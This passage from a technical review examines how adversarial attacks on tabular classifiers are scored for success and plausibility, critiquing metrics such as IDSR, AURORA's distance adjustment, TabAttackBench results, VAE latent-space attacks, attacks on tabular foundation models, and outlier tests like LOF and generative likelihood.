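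Keeping success on its own axis prevents an attack that does nothing from ranking best. This matters for C&W, which sometimes left records unchanged. Its average L2 distance against logistic regression on the phoneme dataset was zero. However, the imperceptibility threshold has the same weakness as the combined score. If 0.181 is an ordinary harmonic mean, an attack with one measure below about 0.05 counts as imperceptible even when the other three are 1. DeepFool's good result is believable because it also has smaller distances and lower outlier rates than the L-infinity attacks on most of the datasets, which readers can check without the combined score.

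### AURORA's distance adjustment

AURORA, an open-source testing tool, reduces an attack's success rate when its examples are distant or invalid. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* describes the calculation. The distance between an original and an altered record combines the Euclidean distance over the scaled numerical columns with the number of one-hot entries that differ. Switching one category therefore adds 2. The tool compares this distance with a threshold:

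T = 2C + the sum of |median| over the numerical columns

Here C is the number of categorical features. If the distance exceeds T, each invalid feature, such as one with two active categories, adds a penalty of T/10 times C. Let x be the amount by which the distance exceeds T, or 0 if it doesn't. The tool multiplies the success rate by an adjustment that depends on x:

- 1, if x = 0
- 1 − 0.9x/T, if x is above 0 but no more than T
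- T / (20(x − T/2)), if x is more than T

An attack gets full credit up to the threshold, and its credit then falls steadily to 10% at twice the threshold. Beyond that, the credit approaches zero but never reaches it.

The paper tests a network intrusion detector built with CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. The detector uses the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. One attack, HopSkipJump, made all 737 records it was tried on pass as harmless. Its typical distance was 145.6, which exceeds the threshold of 4.02 by x = 141.58. The adjustment is 4.02 / (20 × (141.58 − 2.01)) = 0.00144, which reduces the success rate from 100% to 0.14%.

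The next table covers attacks on 1,000 records that aimed for any change of prediction. After the attack has finished, the constrained versions round whole-number columns and keep only the highest value in each one-hot group. A2PM was designed for tabular data and makes only changes that fit preset patterns.

| Attack | Typical distance | Predictions changed | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
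| A2PM | 2.05 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| BoundaryAttack, constrained | 2.0 | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJump, constrained | 4.0 | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| BoundaryAttack, unconstrained | 147.22 | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| HopSkipJump, unconstrained | 147.22 | 81.8% | 0.12% |

The adjustment either left a rate unchanged or reduced it to close to zero, so the case study never tested the gradual part of the formula. The rates reduced that far came from obviously invalid records. Unconstrained HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1, which a simple validity check would have caught.

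The threshold clearly doesn't measure plausibility for categorical features. Changing every categorical feature adds exactly 2C to the distance, which is within the threshold, so no combination of valid category changes can exceed it alone. In the case study, changing both the protocol and the connection state adds 4, and the threshold was between 4.02 and 4.07 for every attack that succeeded. Constrained HopSkipJump, with a typical distance of 4.0, kept full credit even though it assigned some records connection states that appeared in none of the 1,000 clean records. An attack could also change a record's protocol from TCP to UDP but leave its state as "reset", a signal that UDP doesn't have, at a distance of only 2.

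The plausibility of a change to a numerical column depends on how much the column's values vary, which the median does not measure. If a column runs from 0 to 1 with a median of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.01, its median adds 0.5 to the threshold, enough for a change of 50 standard deviations. If the analyst standardises the column, its median is close to 0 and adds almost nothing. The two numerical columns in the case study together contributed at most 0.07.

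All columns also share one threshold, so an attack that leaves the categories unchanged can use all of it on the numerical columns. If the two numerical columns run from 0 to 1, the largest distance an attack can move them is √2, or about 1.41. An attack could then change both from one end of the range to the other without lowering its score. It could also switch one category and stay within the threshold, at a distance of 3.41.

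Small invalid changes can also go unpenalized, because the penalty applies only beyond the threshold. A record changed to have two active connection states instead of one has moved a distance of 1, so under the rule as described it keeps full credit.

The tool also appears to adjust an attack's entire success rate by a single factor based on the median distance, since multiplying the published rates by the factor for the published distance reproduces the adjusted figures. If 51% of an attack's successes are close to the originals and 49% are absurd, the median is close and every success counts, but if the proportions are reversed, almost none do. Adjusting each record separately and then averaging would avoid this jump.

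AURORA finally combines its results into a robustness score for the model:

robustness = 100 − (adjusted targeted success + adjusted misclassification + deterioration) / 3

Deterioration is the relative loss of accuracy, and the tool doesn't adjust it for distance. The standard score averages over all attacks, while the worst-case score uses the most effective attack for each of the three terms.

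| Attacks used | Standard score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| A2PM and constrained versions | 65 | 13 |
| Unconstrained versions | 83 | 73 |

The unconstrained worst case loses about 27 points, nearly all from the unadjusted term, because the same invalid records count in full there and for almost nothing in the other two terms. Adjusting all three terms would be consistent, but it would raise the score to about 99.9, which would be even more misleading because A2PM fooled the same detector on 89.2% of records. The paper warns that a user who tests with unsuitable attacks may misjudge a model as robust.

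### What each score rewards

The three scores disagree most about records that move a long way but still look ordinary, and records that barely move but look strange.

| Score | Attack that changes nothing | Successful record far from the original but typical of the data | Successful record near the original but unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDSR, measured from the mean | 0, if the model was right about every original | Counts in full | Doesn't count |
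| Imperceptibility score | Perfect, or undefined | Poor on proximity, good on outlier rate | Good on proximity, poor on outlier rate |
| AURORA's adjusted success | 0 | Loses credit beyond the threshold | Counts in full |

Only IDSR directly rewards plausibility, and it is limited by how well its outlier test measures plausibility. Three of the four measures in the imperceptibility score, along with AURORA's distance, measure the change from the original record. They suit attacks in which the victim can compare the altered record with the original. A loan officer can't make that comparison, because they see only the submitted form.

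A low combined score is weak evidence that the model is safe. On Phishing, FGSM and PGD both had an IDSR of 0% against the neural network because every successful record was an outlier, yet the VAE attack reached 80.6% against the same network. To judge the model, an evaluator should run several attacks and count the records on which at least one succeeds plausibly. Using only the best attack, as AURORA's worst case does for each term, can greatly understate the model's vulnerability. If two attacks each succeed plausibly on 30% of records, with no overlap, the best attack scores 30%, but the model is vulnerable on 60%.

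## What the metrics have shown on tabular data

*TabAttackBench*, a benchmark by He and colleagues, tests five attacks against four models on eleven datasets. The models are logistic regression, a small neural network and two transformers (TabTransformer and FT-Transformer), which learn how much weight to give each column when interpreting the others. Three of the datasets mix numbers with categories, and eight contain only numbers.

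The attacks fell into two groups by outlier rate. FGSM, BIM and PGD, which limit the L-infinity norm, turned nearly every record into an outlier on most datasets. C&W and DeepFool, which minimise the L2 norm, usually had much lower rates. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Dataset | Encoded columns | FGSM, BIM and PGD | C&W | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 105 | About 100% | 14–34% | 20–46% |
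| COMPAS (criminal risk) | 58 | 100% | 6–9% | 22–51% |
| Electricity (market prices) | 14 | 60–88% | 2–9% | 12–39% |
| house_16H (housing) | 16 | About 100% | 36–65% | 38–74% |
| jm1 (software modules) | 21 | 100% | 16–78% | 52–83% |

He et al. conclude that L2 attacks tend to keep records in distribution, but several datasets are exceptions. On breast cancer records, C&W and DeepFool had outlier rates of 67% to 93%. On MiniBooNE, a particle physics dataset, C&W reached 79% against one model. The opposite happened on phoneme, a speech-sound dataset with only five columns, where BIM had an outlier rate of 11% against TabTransformer and FGSM had 71% against the small neural network.

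Across datasets, the size of a change is also a poor predictor of whether the altered record will be an outlier. On the Higgs physics data, L-infinity attacks moved records by an average L2 distance of only 0.19 to 0.25, yet most of these attacks had outlier rates of 100%. DeepFool moved Adult records further, by 0.30 to 0.41, but produced outliers less than half the time.

### Unequal budgets

The two groups of attacks had different limits on how far they could move a record. He and colleagues raised each attack's budget until its success rate levelled off, then used the most common stopping point as the standard. This was 0.3 for the L-infinity attacks and 1 for the L2 attacks, C&W and DeepFool, which they also capped. An L-infinity budget of ε lets an attack move a record with d columns by an L2 distance of up to ε√d. On Adult, which has 105 columns, the L-infinity attacks could therefore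 move a record by up to 3.07, about three times as far as the L2 attacks.

The published distances suggest that the experiments did not keep to the standard budgets. PGD's average distance on Adult was 4.42 against the neural network, well above the 3.07 that the standard budget allows. On phoneme, a budget of 0.3 allows at most 0.67, but FGSM averaged 1.05 against TabTransformer. An appendix lists a separate budget for every combination of attack, model and dataset, and these distances fit that list. If the experiments used it, the rates in the table also compare models that faced different budgets. This would explain BIM's low rate on phoneme, because the list gives BIM a budget of 0.3 against TabTransformer but gives FGSM and PGD a budget of 1.

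On mixed data, PGD changed about half of the category columns, while FGSM and BIM changed almost none of them when attacking the neural networks. PGD's random starting point is a likelier cause than its projection step, which He and colleagues credit. FGSM moves every column that has a nonzero gradient, so the columns it left alone probably had a gradient of zero. But PGD first shifts every column at random. Category columns hold 0 or 1 and can't leave that range, so clipping cancels only the shifts that would take them outside it, about half of the total.

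With a budget of 1, random shifts to half of Adult's 99 category columns would produce an average distance of about 4.1, close to the 4.42 that PGD recorded. Much of PGD's distance from the original records was therefore probably noise that produced fractional categories, such as a person recorded as partly married and partly single. A test is right to flag such records, but the result is weak evidence about the direction in which PGD searches.

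C&W had the opposite problem and often barely changed the records. Its average L2 distance on Adult was between 0.00 and 0.13, and against logistic regression on jm1 it changed no columns. The appendix lists a C&W budget of 0.01, the smallest listed, for five of the 44 combinations of model and dataset, including both in which C&W changed nothing. Its success rate presumably levelled off immediately because the attack wasn't working. He and colleagues allowed it only ten optimisation steps for each of ten values of its penalty weight, which may have been too few.

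The jm1 result also strengthens the evidence that the benchmark measured distance from the mean rather than from the original record. C&W's outlier rate on that dataset was at least 16% against every model, including the one for which it changed nothing. If the benchmark did measure distance from the mean, at least 16% of the clean jm1 records were already outliers, more than three times the intended 5%.

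Attack settings can distort results for L-infinity attacks too. BIM's success against FT-Transformer fell as its budget grew, from about 35% to nearly 0% on breast cancer records and from 100% to about 40% on MiniBooNE. The drop disappeared when He and colleagues cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20. With the original settings, an outlier rate that included failed attempts would have measured the plausibility of examples from an attack that kept overshooting its target.

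### Deviation per unit of distance

Comparing changes of equal length would be a fairer test of whether L2 attacks follow the shape of the data. The benchmark doesn't do this, but figures from the 2024 study by He and colleagues allow a rough version. That study reports each attack's average L2 distance and its average deviation, which it defines as the Mahalanobis distance between the original and altered records. Dividing the deviation by the L2 distance shows how far an attack goes against the data's correlations per unit of distance. The absolute deviations may be off by a constant factor, but that would not affect a comparison between attacks. The table gives the ratio for attacks on a small neural network.

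| Dataset | FGSM | C&W | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| German credit | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Diabetes | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Breast cancer | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

C&W's ratio is within about a fifth of FGSM's on every dataset, and DeepFool's is always higher than FGSM's. The same holds for attacks on logistic regression. Against the study's third model, a linear support vector classifier, DeepFool's ratio is lower than FGSM's on three datasets and higher on two. These are ratios of averages, so they could hide differences between individual records. Still, they suggest that C&W's deviation is low because its changes are small, and that neither L2 attack generally tends to follow the data.

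DeepFool's total deviation also exceeded FGSM's in seven of the ten combinations of a dataset with either logistic regression or the neural network. On Adult, against the neural network, it was 0.286 for DeepFool and 0.078 for FGSM. These results contradict the study's summary, which calls the L2 attacks more imperceptible overall. DeepFool had no limit on the size of its changes in these experiments, so it could keep altering a record until the prediction changed. In one COMPAS record, it turned an 80-year-old with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38, and raised the length of stay from 0 to 799.

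The study also tested LowProFool, an attack by Ballet and colleagues for numerical tables that tries to avoid the columns most strongly correlated with the label. Its deviation was only slightly lower than FGSM's, averaging 0.1365 compared with 0.1375 when attacking logistic regression on diabetes records. LowProFool raised one patient's glucose from 74 to 199 and body mass index from 29.7 to 67.1, although these were the two columns that mattered most to the model. C&W made smaller changes to the same patient's record, but it still raised glucose to 137 and body mass index to 46. An attack with a low average deviation can therefore still make changes that a doctor would notice.

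### Success and deviation

He and colleagues concluded from the same experiments that attacks on tables face a trade-off between effectiveness and imperceptibility. They compared the deviations of each attack's successful and failed results. For C&W, DeepFool and LowProFool, successes tended to have larger deviations. For FGSM and PGD, this was true only on the COMPAS and diabetes datasets. They left the breast cancer dataset out of the comparison because nearly every attack on it succeeded.

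This comparison is weakened because most of the failures probably did change the model's prediction. With only two labels, flipping a wrong prediction makes it correct, and the study counts that as a failure. DeepFool's success rates were close to the models' accuracy, which suggests that most of its failures were of this kind. Misclassified records often lie near the boundary between the labels, so flipping their predictions takes a smaller change. The smaller deviations among failures may reflect this rather than a need for attackers to deviate more in order to succeed.

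C&W had more genuine failures. It succeeded on 45% of Adult records against the neural network, and an attempt that fails without moving the record far will have a low deviation.

Comparisons between attacks give mixed evidence for a trade-off between deviation and success rate. On Adult, C&W's deviation against the neural network was about a third of FGSM's, but its success rate was 45%, compared with 85% for FGSM. On diabetes records, both attacks succeeded 75% of the time against logistic regression, and C&W's deviation was less than a quarter of FGSM's (0.033 compared with 0.138). FGSM always uses its whole perturbation budget, even on a record that needs only a small change, so an attacker can often reduce deviation by stopping sooner without lowering the success rate. Reducing deviation lowers the success rate only after this excess has been removed.

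### An attack that searches a latent code

The attack in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* uses a VAE trained on real records to keep its adversarial examples plausible. It encodes a record, searches for a nearby latent code whose decoded record fools the classifier, and submits that decoded record. The result should be realistic if the decoder has learned to produce only realistic records.

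The decoder chooses the most probable category for each categorical column, so it can't produce someone who is partly married and partly single. It can still combine valid categories that never occur together. Separately, a move in the latent space can change the record's true label.

The VAE's training loss has four parts:

loss = numerical error + categorical error + β · KL + α · classification error

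The first two terms penalise differences between the original record and the rebuilt one. The last term penalises the errors of a small classifier that predicts the label from the code, which encourages the encoder to keep information about the label. Training with this term made the rebuilt numerical columns more accurate on all six datasets.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each record, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ in each latent dimension, and training draws the code at random from that bell curve. The KL term compares the curve with a standard one. In each dimension it equals:

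½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. Without the KL term, the encoder could place records far apart and give each a tiny σ. The decoder would then get no training on the codes in between, and an attack that reached one of them could produce nonsense. The KL term pulls the codes towards the origin and spreads each one out, so that neighbours overlap and the decoder learns to produce sensible records throughout the region. If the term is too strong, every record gets the same code and the decoder can't distinguish between them.

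The weight β sets this balance, and the paper kept it low. At 0.0001, the setting for the Electricity data, encoding a record ten standard deviations from the origin in one dimension adds about 0.005 to the loss. That is small compared with the average squared error of 0.066 in rebuilding the dataset's numerical columns, so training put little pressure on the VAE to keep its codes together.

To attack a record with code z, the method looks for a change δ that minimises:

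λ · max(margin, 0) + ‖δ‖₂²

The margin is the classifier's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label, computed on the decoded record. It falls to zero when the record reaches the decision boundary. The search starts from δ = 0 and takes up to 300 gradient steps. This is the C&W attack moved into the latent space, except that C&W adjusts the weight of its penalty for each input, while this attack fixes λ at 1 for all inputs.

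With a fixed λ, the attack can stop short on difficult records. Its loss is λ times the original margin if the code is unchanged, and the squared length of the change if it reaches the boundary. When the second value is higher, reaching the boundary would increase the loss. The successes are therefore mostly records that needed only a short move, which helps keep the outlier rate low. On Adult, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased the success rate from 52% to 67% and the average length of the latent change from 0.45 to 0.85. An attacker who wants more successes has to accept larger moves, which shows a trade-off more clearly than the 2024 study's comparison of successes and failures.

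### Results on six datasets

The paper tested the attack on six datasets: Adult, German credit, Electricity, Phishing (features of websites), PenDigits (pen movements of people writing digits) and Covertype (forest types). The three classifiers were a small neural network, a soft decision tree, which sends each record down both branches with different weights, and TabTransformer. The baselines were FGSM and PGD on the records themselves, and PGD and DeltaZ on their latent codes. DeltaZ works only with two labels, so it has no results for PenDigits or Covertype. The table gives the in-distribution success rate (IDSR) against the neural network.

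| Dataset | Records | FGSM | PGD | Latent PGD | DeltaZ | VAE attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 11,430 | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 0% | 0% | 45.7% | – | 56.7% |
| Adult | 30,162 | 20.8% | 20.8% | 12.2% | 50.0% | 42.6% |
| Electricity | 45,312 | 59.6% | 62.6% | 66.4% | 64.6% | 77.8% |
| PenDigits | 10,992 | 77.0% | 85.0% | 61.8% | – | 85.8% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 21.7% | 70.4% | 16.8% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

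The Phishing dataset provides the strongest evidence for searching the latent space. FGSM and PGD fooled the three classifiers on 81% to almost 100% of records, but all the resulting examples were outliers. The VAE attack's IDSR was between 68% and 81%. The contrast was similar on Covertype, although the VAE attack's outlier rate there was 27% to 36%.

The paper reports that its attack always had the best or second-best IDSR, but this ranking includes only the methods that use the VAE. On PenDigits and Covertype there were only two such methods, so neither could rank lower than second. Among all five methods, the VAE attack had the highest IDSR in 11 of the 18 combinations of dataset and classifier, PGD on the original records in four, and DeltaZ in three.

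Searching the latent space did not guarantee plausible adversarial examples. Against the neural network on Adult, latent PGD had an outlier rate of 79.4%, slightly worse than the 78.2% for PGD applied directly to the records. The penalty on the size of the change seems to matter at least as much as where the attack searches.

Latent PGD's high rate also supports the suspicion that the VAE left some of its latent dimensions almost unused. With a budget of 0.5 in each of 16 dimensions, the attack could move a code at most a distance of 2. If the codes had a standard deviation of about one in every direction, as the KL term encourages, such a move would leave most records inside even the stricter outlier threshold. The codes must therefore have varied very little in some directions.

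### Where ordinary attacks did better

PGD beat the VAE attack on German credit against all three classifiers, with an IDSR of 33% to 70% versus 9% to 13%. The dataset has only 1,000 records, and training used 70% of them. The VAE reconstructed just 74% of the categorical entries correctly, compared with more than 95% on the other datasets that have categories. A latent attack can submit only what its decoder produces, so if the decoder poorly reconstructs the columns that determine the classifier's output, changing the latent code gives the attack little control over that output.

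No method that used the VAE fooled any classifier on more than 18.1% of the German records. The VAE attack's success rates of 9% to 13% are below the ordinary error rate of about 20% that the models in the 2024 study had on this dataset, so the experiments probably attacked only records that the classifier had got right. Even so, some of the successes may have come from errors in reconstructing the record rather than from the attack.

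PGD's win is not secure either, because the same poorly trained VAE judged how ordinary its results were.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* concludes that such attacks depend critically on how well the VAE rebuilds records, but German credit is the only dataset that clearly supports this. The VAE explained about 83% of the variation in Phishing's numerical columns, close to the 79% for German credit, but the attack did very well on Phishing. The VAE rebuilt Adult almost perfectly, yet the attack fooled the classifiers on only 29% to 51% of Adult records. The number of training records, the difficulty of the classifier and the fixed λ could also matter.

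Ordinary attacks can also stay in distribution. On Electricity and PenDigits, FGSM and PGD had outlier rates of 0.5% or less, lower than the VAE attack's 2% to 9%. One reason is that their budget was smaller than the paper suggests. It describes an ε of 0.5 as half of each feature's range, but it also standardises the numerical columns, so a shift of 0.5 in one of them is half a standard deviation. Electricity has seven numerical columns and one categorical column, and PenDigits has 16 numerical columns, so there were few ways for shifts of that size to produce an outlier.

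Phishing has 86 columns, 28 of them binary, and most of Covertype's columns are also binary. Moving a binary column by half its range gives it a value that no real record has, and rounding that value may flip the original one. Small shifts can also add up when they go against many correlations at once. These effects would explain why the same budget produced almost no outliers on two datasets and almost only outliers on two others.

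On Electricity, the VAE attack still had the highest IDSR because it succeeded 80% to 89% of the time, compared with 55% to 63% for FGSM and PGD. The VAE attack penalized large changes but had no fixed budget, so the result does not show that it would score highest if every attack had the same limits. Running FGSM and PGD at several budgets and reporting the best IDSR for each would have made the comparison fairer.

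The paper also tried to make the VAE attack change fewer columns by penalising the total size of the changes. On Adult, the penalty reduced the average number of altered columns only from 4.66 to 4.55 out of 12, and it cut the success rate from 51% to 29%. The VAE itself is probably the obstacle. A decoder almost never reproduces a number exactly, and this version of Adult has four numerical columns, so about four columns would count as altered even if the latent code stayed the same. Copying the original numbers back wherever the attack didn't need to change them might help, but the copied values could clash with the rest of the rebuilt record.

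### Judging records in the space that produced them

The outlier test in this paper measures distance in the same latent space that the attack searches. An attack that starts from ordinary records and moves only a short distance in that space will usually score well, so the test partly checks whether the attack achieved its own objective.

Neither the attack nor the test accounts for relationships the VAE fails to learn. Suppose a VAE trained on loan records captures income and debt but misses the link between age and years of employment. The attack might then produce a 19-year-old with forty years of employment from an ordinary latent code, and the test would pass the record. An independent test on the record itself could catch the error.

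*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* defines the outlier test only for a latent code with a perturbation added. FGSM and PGD don't produce such a code, and the paper doesn't explain how it scored their results. The obvious method is to encode each altered record, but this would treat the attacks differently. The test would measure the VAE attack's code before decoding, but the codes for FGSM and PGD records after encoding. Because the decoder and encoder both make errors, re-encoding a decoded record may give a different code. The plausibility of the decoded record is what matters, because the classifier receives that record.

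Because the encoder was trained only on real records, it might exaggerate a harmless oddity in an FGSM record or miss a glaring one. FGSM and PGD disturbed so many columns on Phishing that the outlier rates of 100% probably reflect a real departure from the original data, but the size of the gap between the attacks is uncertain.

As further evidence, the paper plots the original and altered codes together and cites their near-perfect overlap. The plot uses the same latent codes as the outlier test, so it misses whatever the test misses. It also uses t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two by keeping close neighbours together. This can distort larger distances, including the distance from the mean that the outlier test measures.

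A fairer evaluation would turn every attack's output into a finished record and score all the records in the same way. It should use a scorer that the attack didn't use, such as the Mahalanobis distance on the original columns or a second VAE trained on different records. It should also score two control groups, one of untouched records and one of records that the VAE has encoded and decoded without an attack. If the second group looks more ordinary than the first, the VAE is smoothing away unusual features of real records, and this accounts for some of the attack's good score.

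### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is pretrained on a very large number of tables, often synthetic ones. It classifies a new record without further training by processing it together with a set of labelled records, called the context. Research on attacks against these models has so far focused more on domain rules and success rates than on distributional fit.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Their strongest attack, CAA, combines gradient steps with a slower evolutionary search and tries to satisfy each dataset's rules, such as a ban on negative salaries. The table gives the share of positive records, such as phishing sites, that each model still identified. It includes STG, the conventional model that was most robust to CAA.

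| Dataset | TabPFNv2, before and after | TabICL, before and after | STG, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit applications | 59.7% → 9.0% | 59.6% → 10.2% | 66.0% → 52.6% |
| Phishing sites | 97.1% → 25.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 93.3% → 56.9% |
| Intensive-care patients | 70.7% → 30.8% | 75.5% → 30.5% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

An altered record that obeys the rules is valid, but it could still be an outlier. The credit data have nine rules for 28 features, so the rules allow many combinations that no applicant would have. The norm budget doesn't rule these out either. When Djilani and colleagues doubled it from 0.5 to 1, the models' accuracy hardly changed on the credit and phishing data, which suggests that the attack had little need for the larger budget. An outlier test on the same records would show whether the attack could also succeed while staying close to the data.

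They also found that they could defend a model by repeatedly replacing records in its context with attacked versions that kept their correct labels. On the credit data, this raised TabPFNv2's accuracy under CAA from 9.0% to 41.2% and barely changed its accuracy on unaltered records. The context then no longer represents the real data, so evaluators should measure plausibility against a separate, clean sample.

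In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) classify attacks by their distributional realism, their stage, and whether they use correct labels. They categorize each attack by its design and do not score it. They tested TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost, a conventional model built from decision trees, on two datasets of network traffic.

Two of their attacks, one very unrealistic and the other very realistic, changed the context instead of the record to be classified. The first inserted a trigger, a fixed pattern that set selected columns to ten standard deviations above the mean, into malicious records and labelled them harmless. With only ten such records in a context of 2,000, the models classified 96% to 100% of new malicious records with the trigger as harmless. The second attack could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled records went into the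 context, and it favoured those closest to the opposite class. Even when these made up 20% of the context, accuracy did not systematically decline.

The two attacks differ in more than realism, so the contrast between them does not establish that plausible attacks are weak. The trigger attack also used false labels, and it aimed at specific records instead of overall accuracy. Nassiri and colleagues caution that their result covers only one way of choosing genuine records. A simple outlier check on the context would probably catch a value ten standard deviations from the mean, so the trigger attack's success rate is poor evidence of how well it would work against a system with such a check.

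They also altered the records to be classified with a version of PGD and compared the results with random noise of the same maximum size. On one dataset, with a budget of 0.05 standard deviations, PGD changed TabICL's prediction 35 percentage points more often than noise did. At a budget of 0.5, the difference was less than one point. TabICL failed on almost any change of that size, so PGD's high success rate there was not evidence that it chose its changes well. Against XGBoost on the other dataset, PGD at the same budget changed 65% of predictions and noise changed 26%. The attack could change any column and did not enforce the rules of network traffic, so Nassiri and colleagues present these rates as measures of the models' weaknesses and do not claim that an attacker could send the corresponding traffic.

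## Other tests of distributional fit

The Mahalanobis distance (MD) summarizes a dataset with one mean and one covariance matrix, so a record in an empty gap between clusters can get the best score. Other tests describe the data in more detail. Some score one input at a time, as a working detector must, while others compare a set of altered inputs with a set of real ones.

| Test | What it takes in | What it returns |
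|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | One input and a set of real records | Distance to the closest real record |
| Local outlier factor | One input and a set of real records | How sparse the input's surroundings are compared with its neighbours'; about 1 is ordinary |
| Reconstruction error | One input and a network that compresses and rebuilds data | Gap between the input and its rebuilt copy |
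| Likelihood | One input and a generative model | Probability density at that input |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Two sets and a similarity function | Distance between the sets; near 0 if they share a distribution |
| Fréchet Inception Distance | Two sets of images and an image network | Distance between the means and covariances of their features |
| Classifier two-sample test | Two sets | How accurately a classifier separates them; 50% is chance |

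### Distance to real records

In the earlier example of a company where half the staff work about 10 hours a week and half about 40, a record of 25 hours has an MD of 0, but its nearest-neighbour distance shows that it is unusual. If the company has 1,000 employees, the closest real record is probably about 9 hours away, while most employees have a colleague whose hours are within a few minutes of their own.

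The evaluator has to leave the original record out of the reference set. Otherwise the real record closest to a slightly altered one will usually be its original, and the test will only measure the size of the change. Like a norm, the result also depends on how the evaluator scales and encodes the columns.

A single cut-off on nearest-neighbour distance works badly when some regions of the data are crowded and others sparse. Suppose clerks' salaries are spaced $500 apart and executives' salaries $20,000 apart. A salary $5,000 above the best-paid clerk's and one $5,000 above the best-paid executive's both have a nearest-neighbour distance of $5,000, but only the first is odd.

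The local outlier factor (LOF) allows for this by comparing the density around a record with the density around its neighbours. Let r(b) be the distance from record b to its k-th nearest neighbour, and d(a, b) the distance between a and b. Then:

- reach(a, b) = the larger of r(b) and d(a, b)
- density(a) = 1 / (average reach from a to its k nearest neighbours)
- LOF(a) = (average density of those neighbours) / density(a)

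With k = 1, the record near the clerks has a reach of $5,000 and its neighbour has a reach of $500, so its LOF is 10. The record near the executives has a reach of $20,000, the same as its neighbour's, so its LOF is 1.

*Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work by Kanamori and colleagues that combined LOF with MD to suggest realistic changes a rejected loan applicant could make to get a different decision.

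### Reconstruction error

If an autoencoder, such as a VAE, rebuilds an input badly, the input probably lacks the regularities that the network learned from real data.

Suppose income and debt are standardised and strongly correlated, and a model compresses them into a one-number code that records only the position along the diagonal where they rise together. The model reconstructs a record at (1, −1) as (0, 0), an error of 1.41. It reconstructs records at (1, 1) and (100, 100) exactly, although nobody has an income 100 standard deviations above the mean. Reconstruction error measures how far a record is from the surface on which the data lie (here, the diagonal), but not how far it has moved along that surface. An evaluator can detect both kinds of change by also checking whether the code is typical of real data.

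The test also depends on the size of the code, because a code that is too small loses unusual but genuine details and causes the test to flag real people, while a code large enough to copy any input prevents it from flagging anyone.

### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the data distribution well enough to produce new examples, and many such models can also compute the density at a given input. Mathov and colleagues call an altered table row x′ with true label y consistent if its density p(x′ | y) exceeds a chosen threshold. This definition excludes a record that lists 2.5 children or one whose year of death precedes the year of birth, even if each year is common on its own.

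Conditioning on the label makes the test stricter, because a record that is ordinary among people who repay their loans may be very rare among people who default. A loan officer doesn't know the true label, so p(x′) is closer to what the officer could check.

The definition can be hard to apply. In Mathov and colleagues' experiments, the attack succeeded on 94% to 99.8% of records against the model it was built on. But its correction step guarantees only that each value is possible by itself, and Mathov and colleagues leave a proper test of combinations of values to future work.

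*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) documents a more surprising failure of likelihood. They trained a generative model called Glow on one image collection and computed the density it assigned to images from another. They report bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means the model gives the image a higher likelihood.

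| Training images | New images from the same collection | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

The model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle pictures, assigned much higher likelihood to house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. The average gap is about 3,300 bits per image of 3,072 values, which corresponds to a density 2^3,300 times as high. VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 pictures than to house numbers.

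Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the foreign images' lower variance. Suppose, for example, that real data are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 independent directions, and foreign data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The log density under the real data's distribution is a constant minus half the squared distance from the mean. The squared distance averages 100 for real points and 25 for foreign ones, so the foreign points' log density is higher by 37.5 on average. This difference corresponds to a density about 10^16 times higher.

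### High density is not typical

The mean itself scores best. In this example its density is e^50 times that of a typical real point, but real points lie about √100 = 10 from it, and fewer than one in a trillion lie within 5.

This is because the probability of landing in a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and in 100 dimensions a ball of radius 5 has only 1/2^100 of the volume of a ball of radius 10. The high density near the centre can't make up for such a small volume, so most of the probability lies in a thin shell, which forms the distribution's typical set.

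Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that this also explains the failures on images. An all-black image had the highest density of any input they had tried on a model of clothing pictures, but the model never produced one. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found something similar in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The highest-density images were blurry or looked like cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. An attack that only raised the likelihood of its results could therefore make them less realistic.

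The usual Mahalanobis distance (MD) test also misses records that are too close to the mean, because it flags only those that are too far from it. A two-sided test would flag both. In 100 dimensions, 95% of real Gaussian records have an MD between about 8.6 and 11.4, so a record at the mean would fail the two-sided test.

Nalisnick and colleagues extend this to any model with a computable likelihood. Their test statistic is

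|average of −log p(x) over the tested inputs − H|

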